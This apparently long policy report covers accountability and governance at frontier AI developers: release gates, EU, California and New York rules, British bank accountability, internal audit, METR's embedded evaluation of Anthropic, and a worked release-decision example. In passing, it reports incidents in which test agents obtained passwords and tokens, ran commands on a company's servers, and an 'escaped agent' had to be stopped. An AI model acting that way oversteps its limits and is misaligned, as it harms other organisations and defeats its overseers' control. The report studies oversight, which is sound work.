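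The board was weak because it relied on the people who wanted to run the test to report it. Microsoft could give users the model without any action by the board, so the lack of approval did not stop the test. The test may have been a small trial that someone did not consider a release. A company can avoid that confusion by defining a release as the first use by anyone outside the two companies.

A technical control would be stronger than a definition. OpenAI's Control Room blocks model output to research jobs that lack a valid identification number. A developer could handle releases the same way, blocking a model's output to outside users until the reviewing body had issued an approval number. Staff could still get around this control, but only deliberately, and the attempt would leave a record.

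### Four causes, and what speed has to do with them

The cases sort roughly into four causes:

| Cause | Cases | Does a faster schedule make it worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had the job of watching the work | The ExploitGym runs of July 2026 | Somewhat |
| Evidence came too late | Shortened tests in 2025; OpenAI's slow review of old activity logs | Yes, directly |
| Responsibility was split across a boundary | The observation of late May; the delayed stop in September; tests with outside partners, probably including some of the Anthropic and Meta incidents | Very little |
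| Someone bypassed a gate | The GPT-4 test in India | It supplies a motive |

The advice of 27 June does not fit any of these rows. OpenAI's responders had timely evidence and evidently had enough standing to advise on stopping the run, but they misjudged the evidence. Better reporting lines would have corrected the mistake only if the alert had also gone to someone who knew about the activity in May.

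Speed does the most harm when evidence takes a fixed time to produce. If a trial needs two months and the launch is in one, the result won't be ready, however well the teams cooperate. Speed also makes it more likely that work will go unmonitored, because staff who run many evaluations at once have less attention for each. However, Pachocki attributed the missed test at OpenAI to the company misjudging the model, and a company moving at half the pace with the same list of monitored work would have missed it too.

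Haste explains very little of what goes wrong when responsibility is split between teams. The team that saw the message board in late May had weeks to tell someone. More time would not have helped if its members did not know whom to tell, or that anyone needed to know. Delaying the launch would not have made clear to the staff on duty in September which of them had to stop the run.

The speed of the agents is a separate problem from the speed of the release schedule. In July, agents went from finding usable Hugging Face passwords and tokens to running commands on the company's servers in little more than a day. Confusion about duties that once wasted an afternoon can now expose another company's private data, even if the developer has no launch planned. Developers could reduce this risk with a tested automatic stop, but not by slowing releases.

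Competition may explain why someone wanted to bypass a review gate, but not why they were able to. Schedule pressure seems more likely to have influenced the 7 July restart than any other decision, given that executives had told worried employees that testing had to move as fast as possible. OpenAI has not explained why it restarted so soon. It spent 11 days on a similar decision in September, when competition was no weaker, so the pace in July was probably a choice.

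## What must developers put in writing by law?

Large AI developers must publish rules for managing catastrophic risk, describe their internal governance and report to regulators on their models. But the European Union, California and New York do not require them to keep the evidence, objections and decision about a model in one record. The European rules come closest, because under them companies explain how they decided to go ahead. The American laws mostly hold companies to rules the companies wrote themselves. British banking rules go further on personal accountability, since every senior manager at a bank needs a written statement of their responsibilities.

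### Four responsibilities in the European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which broadly means the most advanced models. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the Act's voluntary Code of Practice. Independent experts led the drafting of the relevant part of the code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

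A company that declines to sign the code must still meet the duties and show by other means that it does (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The duties took effect in August 2025. The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

Companies that sign the code must divide responsibility for systemic risk into four parts:

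- **Oversight:** A board committee or another suitable independent body supervises how the company manages the risk.
- **Ownership:** The executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, also manage it.
- **Support and monitoring:** An executive who does not run those activities helps the owners, monitors their work and carries out risk assessments.
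- **Assurance:** Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate, with help from outsiders where appropriate.

The last three parts closely follow the Three Lines model and give the commercial function a formal duty. In the invented case, the executive who wanted to honour the customer's contract might also have to manage the risk that the model helps someone make a weapon.

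Under the code, this arrangement automatically counts as compliance, but companies may divide the work differently if the responsibilities are clear and suit their structure. In this arrangement, the executive responsible for monitoring must not also be responsible for research or product development. Since July 2026, OpenAI's safety teams have reported to a vice president of research and safety. If that person is also responsible for monitoring, OpenAI would have to justify its structure in some other way. OpenAI may have given the monitoring responsibility to someone else, but its public framework does not name anyone.

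Signatories must also give the people with these responsibilities appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The code sets no minimum, so it would not have determined how many chips OpenAI's Superalignment team should have had. But it requires senior management to oversee the allocation, and a regulator could ask to see how they did so.

The duty to promote a healthy risk culture is even looser. The European Commission lists possible signs of one, such as staff challenging decisions, managers acting on reports, and employees saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. These are only examples, though a survey would be cheap. A survey at OpenAI could have shown whether the October 2026 dismissals made other safety staff afraid to speak.

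### Why the company decided to go ahead

The code's nearest equivalent to an accountability account is the Model Report, which a company sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In it, the company must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

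The AI Office should get the report by the time the model goes on the market. The Office can give a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days, but only if the company promptly sends an interim report that contains its reasons for proceeding. The company therefore has to work out its justification before launch.

The code also handles changes after launch better than a system card does. If the invented company exempted its large customer from the biology filter, the exemption would probably undermine the original justification. The company would then have to finish a new risk assessment and update the report before giving the customer the changed version.

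However, a company could describe how it made a decision without naming the person who made it or mentioning anyone who objected. The company also writes the report for a regulator, and the code does not require product or sales staff to read it.

Signatories to the code must separately keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk management so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. They need not keep this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. This saves companies from copying everything into a new system, but a record assembled a year later depends on what staff can still find and on the memories of people who already know how the launch turned out. According to the code's introduction, information about serious incidents is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten before a company learns that something has gone wrong. Information about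 decisions can be lost in the same way, and a dated list of links to the original documents would avoid most of these problems with little effort.

### California enforces the company's own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, these developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a kind the law specifies.

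The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. One is the internal governance that ensures the company carries out the rest. Another is how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not specify what good governance looks like, so a company can comply without naming who decides or giving anyone the power to refuse.

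The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. SB 53 makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer risks a penalty for a single unsigned release if it has promised never to release a model without the safety chief's signature, but risks very little if it has promised only "appropriate review." Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, as long as they publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

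SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. They cover the risk but not the approval, so the state might learn that staff were using a powerful model but not who had allowed it.

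### Who can use California's reporting channel?

Large developers in California must also provide a way for certain employees to report anonymously that the company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking SB 53. The company has to update the employee every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

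SB 53 partly fills a gap in Anthropic's reporting policy, which does not guarantee that a complaint only about the chief executive will reach a board member. If the complaint falls under the law, the other directors should see it within about three months.

The channel is for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The testers in the invented company would qualify, but a salesperson who knew that the company had promised a customer unfiltered access probably would not. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

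SB 53 also forbids retaliation against eligible employees who take such concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Outside evaluators are not protected recipients, so the law might not help a researcher in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, which reportedly concerned material passed to an outside safety organisation.

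### New York's stricter copy

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The amended law, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies much of SB 53, including the duties on internal governance. The main differences are these:

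| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each subject | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" each subject |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator agrees to |
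| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred |
| Internal reporting channel for staff | Yes | No |
| Largest penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York also requires large developers to file a statement that lists their main owners, their offices and three contacts. The first contact is responsible for taking the government's questions, but need not have had any part in the decision to release a model.

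The new office that receives these filings is part of the Department of Financial Services, New York's banking and insurance regulator. The department already requires the top executive and the head of information security at many firms it supervises to sign a yearly cybersecurity statement. The RAISE Act allows the office to consider further reporting requirements, so the office could perhaps ask AI developers to name the executives who approve releases and internal use.

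Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Could federal law override the states?

No federal statute had overridden these state laws by early December 2026. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House followed with a legislative framework in March 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

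The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed that it override only weaker state laws. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may advance the new version without the Republican co-author.

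The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) might change internal governance less than the argument over it suggests. It also requires a published framework that covers governance practices, release decisions and internal use, in wording close to California's. It adds a yearly independent audit of whether the company follows its framework. The July text lets the federal government set minimum requirements for these frameworks. If those requirements were specific enough, they could reduce the advantage of making vague promises.

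### OpenAI's two companies and two documents

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework divides legal responsibility between two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with SB 53 in the United States. OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of the models in the EU, is responsible for compliance with the European code.

This division makes legal sense, but it doesn't show who decides. For that, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of its Preparedness Framework, which gives the chief executive or a designee the final say. The Irish directors therefore oversee risks that depend largely on decisions by executives at another company in the group.

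Using two documents also makes it less clear what California can enforce. OpenAI designates the newer document as its framework under SB 53 and describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which sometimes goes beyond legal requirements. Suppose OpenAI released a model with High capability without the Safeguards Report that the Preparedness Framework requires. The attorney general could argue that the reference makes the appendix part of the legal framework. OpenAI could reply that the reference only directs readers to more detail. OpenAI could remove this doubt by copying its decision rules into the legal document.

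The law has in some ways expanded what OpenAI puts in writing. The newer framework covers harmful manipulation, while the Preparedness Framework excludes persuasion. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, however. It also commits to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and when that reasoning might no longer hold.

OpenAI's public wording is looser than the code's in one respect. The code lets a company skip the six-monthly update of a Model Report if the model's capabilities, its tendencies and the tools it can use have not changed. OpenAI's version of this exception mentions only material changes in capabilities. A model that became less honest without becoming more capable could therefore qualify for OpenAI's exception but might not qualify for the code's. The public document is a summary, so the full version that goes to the AI Office may be stricter.

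### What British banks have to write down

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Britain responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. Regulators must approve each senior manager before they start work, and each has a statement of their responsibilities.

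The bank also keeps a single responsibilities map, which shows its reporting lines and how the statements fit together. Regulators prescribe certain responsibilities that the bank must assign to someone. If something goes wrong, regulators can act against the senior manager in charge of that area, but they must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Under the "certification" part of the regime, banks check every year that less senior staff whose jobs could cause significant harm are fit to do them.

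The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, evaluated the regime in 2020. About 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed thought the regime was improving individual behaviour. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because firms had a reason to please the regulator and other reforms were changing banks at the same time. It does not show that the regime prevented any bank failures or large losses.

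The Financial Conduct Authority, the other regulator, reviewed the regime's progress at banks in 2019. It found that senior managers generally understood what they were accountable for, but many firms could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business, so expectations for more junior staff were not always clear. In July 2025, the government and the regulators proposed simplifying the regime, aiming to halve its burden on firms.

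The regulators have fined few senior managers, but two cases resemble problems at AI developers. In 2018, they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that Barclays was treating as a whistleblower's report. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 over the bank's 2018 move to a new computer system, which left many customers without access to their accounts. Abarca had not done enough to check that the supplier running the system was ready. AI developers make a similar mistake when they assume that an outside testing company has cut a test environment off from the internet.

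### What would carry over to AI developers?

The map would be the easiest part to copy. An AI developer could draw one up within weeks, without waiting for a new law. It could list its major decisions, from starting a training run to exempting a customer from a filter, and put one executive's name beside each. The map would have to include duties that fall between teams, such as monitoring evaluations and restarting tests after a security incident. If OpenAI had drawn up a map like this before July 2026, it might have found that no executive was responsible for monitoring tests such as ExploitGym.

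Naming an executive would help less with decisions made in the middle of the night. It would not have told the staff on duty in September 2026 which of them had to stop the escaped agent, though it would have identified the person who should have decided that in advance and tested the automatic stop.

Personal penalties would be harder to transfer from banking to AI. A banking regulator can judge "reasonable steps" against established rules and its experience of many similar firms. There are few AI developers to compare, and experts still disagree about which tests show that a model is safe. An executive who feared a fine might delay every uncertain release or collect favourable memos as a defence. Regulators could reduce both problems by starting with conduct that is easier to judge, such as ignoring an alarm, hiding an objection or breaking a written condition of release.

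California and New York have no power to approve an AI developer's executives or ban them from the industry. The European code comes closer to the British approach, because its Model Report and its four responsibilities could together show who had to manage a risk and why the company accepted it. The AI Office could ask signatories to submit a responsibilities map with their frameworks, which must already describe how each signatory allocates responsibility.

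## Who checks that the account is true?

Few people outside management are responsible for checking how an AI developer handles its most dangerous models. No frontier developer appears to have publicly described an internal audit team for the catastrophic risks of its models. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company's August Risk Report had understated how fast its progress was accelerating. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public cannot verify much of that conclusion.

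### What an internal auditor would do

Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that "internal audit" in corporate governance means a team that examines whether a company's risk management works. The team is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. A safety team that checks a colleague's test results is not doing internal audit in this sense, because its head answers to executives whose decisions the team may have to criticise.

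At the invented company, an auditor might pick last quarter's launch and compare its record with the original evidence, without having to judge whether the launch was wise. If the record includes a claim that every customer had the biology filter, the auditor would look at the large customer's software settings instead of asking the sales team. The auditor would also check that customers received the same version of the model that the testers had tried, and ask the testers whether any objection is missing from the record.

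*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts internal audits into three levels. Model audits check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can do and whether its filters withstand attack. System audits cover access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. Governance audits check whether the right people made the decision with the right information.

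Findings about a model are the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most to produce and go out of date fastest, because attackers learn new tricks and the company trains new models. Findings about governance cost little and stay current longer, but they can be badly wrong about what happens in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach but had not patched known weaknesses. Similarly, an auditor who read only OpenAI's policies in June 2026 would not have learned that nobody was monitoring ExploitGym.

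### Who should do it, how often and with what access

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Employees know the systems and can examine secrets without taking them outside the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, though it may also be selling the company advice. Gomez and colleagues favour employing a chief audit executive who is responsible for the audit plan and brings in specialists. A young company can start without a full team. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and was doing most of it in-house by 2024.

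Expertise is the scarcest resource, because few people understand both auditing and frontier models, and many who understand the models work on the teams that need auditing. An engineer who moved from a safety team to the audit team would have to wait before auditing any protection they had helped design.

Companies usually audit their riskiest areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI releases at about 110 days, so a developer could ship three models between annual audits. Auditing everything each quarter would take staff away from the safety work under review. Gomez and colleagues instead propose annual reviews of governance, more frequent reviews where risks change fastest, and a rapid six-to-eight-week review after a shock. Software could check some controls continuously, but it would need to be checked too.

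Anthropic's August Risk Report shows why the interval between checks matters. It disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests and answers, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had not noticed the gap earlier and revised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Yearly audits could have missed the gap if one finished just before it opened and the next began after it closed. A daily test that sent a few forbidden questions through the filters might have found the problem within days, depending on what the gap was.

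Auditors normally have a right to see everything. At an AI developer, that would include model weights, which a thief could use to cause a catastrophe. But auditors who see only policies and procedures can tell whether a rule is well designed but not whether anyone follows it. To check compliance, they need interviews, incident records and often technical logs. Gomez and colleagues suggest controlled access, as when OpenAI let Apollo Research read the private reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models, with limits on time and volume. If a company refuses even that, its auditors should state that they can give only limited assurance.

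Schuett warns that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on the auditors' ability to recognise a bad practice. Neither paper has data from an AI developer that has tried internal audit. Governance is probably the most sensible place to start, because auditing it depends least on rare expertise.

### What outside raters found in the policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation SaferAI, graded the published safety policies of 12 developers. It scored each policy from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher made the first assessment of the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

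Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and the median was 18. In governance the median was 20 per cent, but a company that copied its rivals' best rule on every criterion would have scored 75. This was the widest such gap in the study, and it suggests that most developers could improve their governance by adopting rules their rivals already have.

| Developer | Governance overall | Internal audit | External audit | Board risk committee | Staff can speak up |
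|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% | 25% | 90% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 38% | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 90% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 50% | 90% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 50% | 10% | 10% or less | 75% |

Seven of the 12 developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest because its policy falls under the company's ordinary governance, which includes internal audit. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Microsoft's auditors examine AI risks themselves or only check that staff follow procedure. Risk culture was also weak, with eight developers scoring 10 per cent or less for building awareness of risk into daily work. The chip maker NVIDIA, however, scored 75 per cent for measures such as regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger.

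These grades are for companies' documents, not their conduct. As Stelling and colleagues note, xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, and another company might do more in private than it promises in public. OpenAI's 90 per cent for its board committee is based on the committee's powers on paper, and doesn't measure whether its members hear of a decision in time. SaferAI also helped to write G42's policy, which came third overall. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

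There is no clear public evidence that any frontier developer has since set up an internal audit function for catastrophic risk. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta surely have internal auditors, as large listed companies do, and Anthropic probably has some now that its shares trade publicly. But those auditors could spend all their time on financial accounts and computer systems and never review a weapons trial. The European code requires signatories to make someone responsible for assurance, so the AI Office may know more than the public does.

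### How Anthropic checks its own compliance

Anthropic's May 2025 policy provided for internal compliance reviews and an outside review about once a year. Stelling and colleagues point out that the outside review covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In the invented case, such a reviewer could confirm that the testers had filed their report and that the right executives had signed the launch decision, but judging whether a small, inconclusive trial justified the launch would be outside the reviewer's remit.

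In its October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted four lapses. Besides finishing one round of tests three days late, it had:

- changed its tests of model autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update
- left basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability out of some tests
- failed to design the tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned

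Anthropic judged that all four breaches posed minimal risk. In three cases it responded partly by changing the policy, for instance by allowing six months between rounds of tests instead of three. That change was reasonable, since rushing makes tests worse. But when the same company finds the breach, decides it was harmless and rewrites the rule, somebody else ought to review all three steps.

A reviewer who compares conduct only with the current rules can also miss a promise that the company has dropped from them. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of protections, ASL-4, by the time a model reached the third. Claude Opus 4 became its first model at the third level in May 2025, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the current policy did not define the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old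 approach. It later added that the policy did define the dangerous abilities that would trigger the fourth level, but the policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests promised in 2023. Anthropic was probably not breaking any rule then in force, so a compliance review should also cover changes to the rules.

Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also had the power to approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers for its Risk Reports. This is a useful protection because Anthropic could otherwise choose lenient reviewers.

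### Evaluators inside the building

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

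METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. This is progress, because none of the 12 policies that Stelling and colleagues graded promised that outside evaluators could write their reports without interference.

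Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. Those with the least access investigate a narrow question and need the company's permission to publish. A middle group will receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, but needs Anthropic's permission to publish. An independent verdict would be especially valuable here because the classifier gap concerned the same kind of weapons.

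OpenAI set out its own terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay can matter more than a redaction, because if an assessor finds a problem ten days before a launch and publishes three weeks later, customers will already be using the model.

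Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. Those inspectors have legal authority, whereas METR is there by agreement and its main power is to publish. Before the terms were final, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in the talks.

The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic's evaluators must not own shares in the company or receive funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. An evaluator whose research depends on that access could lose it by publishing a harsh report.

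### Three statements about the speed of research

Anthropic's policy treats AI that greatly speeds up AI research as a danger in itself, because new abilities could arrive before the protections against them. METR (2026), a review from May, concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report had not adequately supported its case on this risk. METR objected that the report relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey, and that its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of that research.

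The August report covered February to July. According to an excerpt carried by the investor site Webull, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems. AI made the company's research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not yet believe that it had doubled the pace. Anthropic rated the risk as low and judged that the threshold for additional safeguards had not been met. It also said it was less confident than before, because its models had begun to reach the maximum scores on its most concrete tests.

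METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to thezvi, METR's researchers had seen scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff, and forecasts for a future model, and had interviewed about 15 key employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR also read a private version of the August report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

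Five days later, Anthropic amended the securities filing for its share sale to say it had met the threshold. It based this statement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

| | August Risk Report | METR, 5 November | Securities filing, 10 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much faster is research than it would be without AI? | How much faster are models improving than in 2024–25? | Has Anthropic met its own threshold? |
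| Answer | Significantly, but less than twice | About twice | Yes |
| Main basis | Tests and Anthropic's own judgement | Benchmark scores, internal data and interviews | Expected progress |

The first two statements disagree less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. METR guesses that about 80 per cent of the acceleration comes from AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's best estimate from benchmark scores is that models now improve 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of that 0.9 increase, or 0.72, the rate without AI would be 1.18 times the earlier one (1.9 − 0.72). On these figures, progress is about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI (1.9 ÷ 1.18), which fits "significantly, but less than twice".

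This calculation is rough. It ignores the help that AI already gave before October 2025, and METR also found its interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace. But the calculation means that METR's criticism of the August report probably rests on more than the headline numbers, and outsiders can't see what other evidence METR had.

Newer evidence explains part of the difference. The August report disclosed Model 2, an unreleased system more capable than any Anthropic had released, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that two more models finished training between August and October. An earlier company estimate that left out the newest models put the acceleration at 1.7 instead of 1.9. METR, however, was complaining about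 what Anthropic told the public in the August report.

The change from "not met" to "met" is harder to assess. In April, Anthropic clarified that its threshold referred to doubling the rate at which AI capabilities advance, not the productivity of its researchers, and it revised the wording again by July. The threshold applies whether the company observes this speed-up or only expects it, so the two statements could both be honest if Anthropic's expectations rose between August and November. An accountability account should include the company's August forecast and the name of the person who judged that it fell short, because someone would need both to check this.

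METR's report may have prompted the new statement, but the timing doesn't prove it. On the day METR published, Anthropic was already promising its own analysis of where it stood against its policy. It was also about to sell shares, and misleading investors can lead to lawsuits, so it had a separate reason to be careful about what the filing left out.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR did this work under an older agreement than the one for its embedded team. The older agreement let Anthropic redact anything not already public. METR could still publish its broad conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a few cases, Anthropic had judged information too sensitive to show METR at all.

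Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave two reasons for the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster. That would worsen the risk METR was worried about. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and called the decision a trade-off that Anthropic was still weighing.

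The roadmap argument is strong, but the commercial one gives the public much less reason to accept the gaps. Outsiders cannot tell which argument explains a gap, because a method that would help a dangerous rival would also help an ordinary competitor. As Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, McCandlish is one of the two people who must approve each Risk Report, so he was defending limits on a check of the kind of document he approves. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that he is the company's chief architect. He also leads much of its safety work, so Anthropic's second approval apparently comes from someone with both safety and capability duties.

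The evidence that remains in the public version needs some caution. The 1.9 figure comes from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who study the acceleration for the company. They presumably know the data best but may share the company's blind spots. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR's researchers disagreed on some points, and METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

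The terms for the embedded team should let Anthropic redact less. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture among the permitted redactions. Usefulness to a competitor is not a listed reason for redaction, though Anthropic could try to classify a good deal of information as architectural detail. METR's first report under the new terms will show how narrow the categories are.

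Readers currently have to assume that Anthropic has not hidden the worst. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, makes that assumption explicit, even though it praises the August document for volunteering alarming information. One remedy is to have someone with no stake in the company read the full METR report and state publicly whether the unpublished evidence supports the conclusions. A regulator could do this without publishing any of the evidence. Thezvi would go further and have Congress subpoena the evidence.

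## How could one release be recorded in a single account?

A developer can record a release in a single log entry of about a page. It can first use a responsibility matrix to settle who has to contribute, and control-structure analysis to find what information each decision-maker is missing. Organisations in other fields have used all three methods for years, but there is no good evidence yet that any of them makes AI releases safer.

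### Three accurate reports

Suppose the company has a second model to sell. Every name and figure in this example is invented. A contract with a large customer sets the launch for 1 March, and the finance team estimates that each day of delay would cost $2 million.

Evaluators in the safety team give the model 300 questions about making biological weapons. The model answers 138 correctly, or 46 per cent, and the company's threshold is 50 per cent. The capability team sees the score and reports that the model is "below threshold".

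The safety team treats the 300 questions as a sample of all the questions it could have asked. A different 300 would give a somewhat different score, and the 95 per cent interval around the model's score of 46 per cent runs from roughly 40 to 52 per cent (the margin is 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 300), or about 5.6 percentage points). The team therefore reports that it "cannot rule out" that the model has reached the threshold. The team also attacks the model's filter 1,000 times, and the filter stops 985 attacks, short of the target of 990.

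The sales team has a signed contract and a customer who is ready to start. It reports that the launch is "on schedule".

All three reports are accurate. The capability team describes what the model scored, while the safety team describes what it might be able to do. The capability team has the better reading if the company's policy sets the threshold at "50 per cent on the test", but the safety team does if the policy refers to the underlying ability. The sales team's report covers preparations for the launch and has no section for test results. A chief executive who heard the three reports in separate meetings could launch on 1 March without anyone having misled her.

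The filter result is uncertain too. If the filter let through exactly 1 per cent of attacks, 15 or more would still get through in about one in 12 tests of this size. The head of sales could fairly say that the result may have been bad luck. A safety team that relies on statistical uncertainty about the danger test has to accept it here as well.

### Who has to contribute?

A responsibility matrix, which project managers call a RACI chart, is a table that shows who is responsible for each task, who is accountable for it, and who must be consulted or informed. In *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, the responsible person does the work and the accountable person ultimately answers for it. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) adds that several people can share the work, but only one can be accountable.

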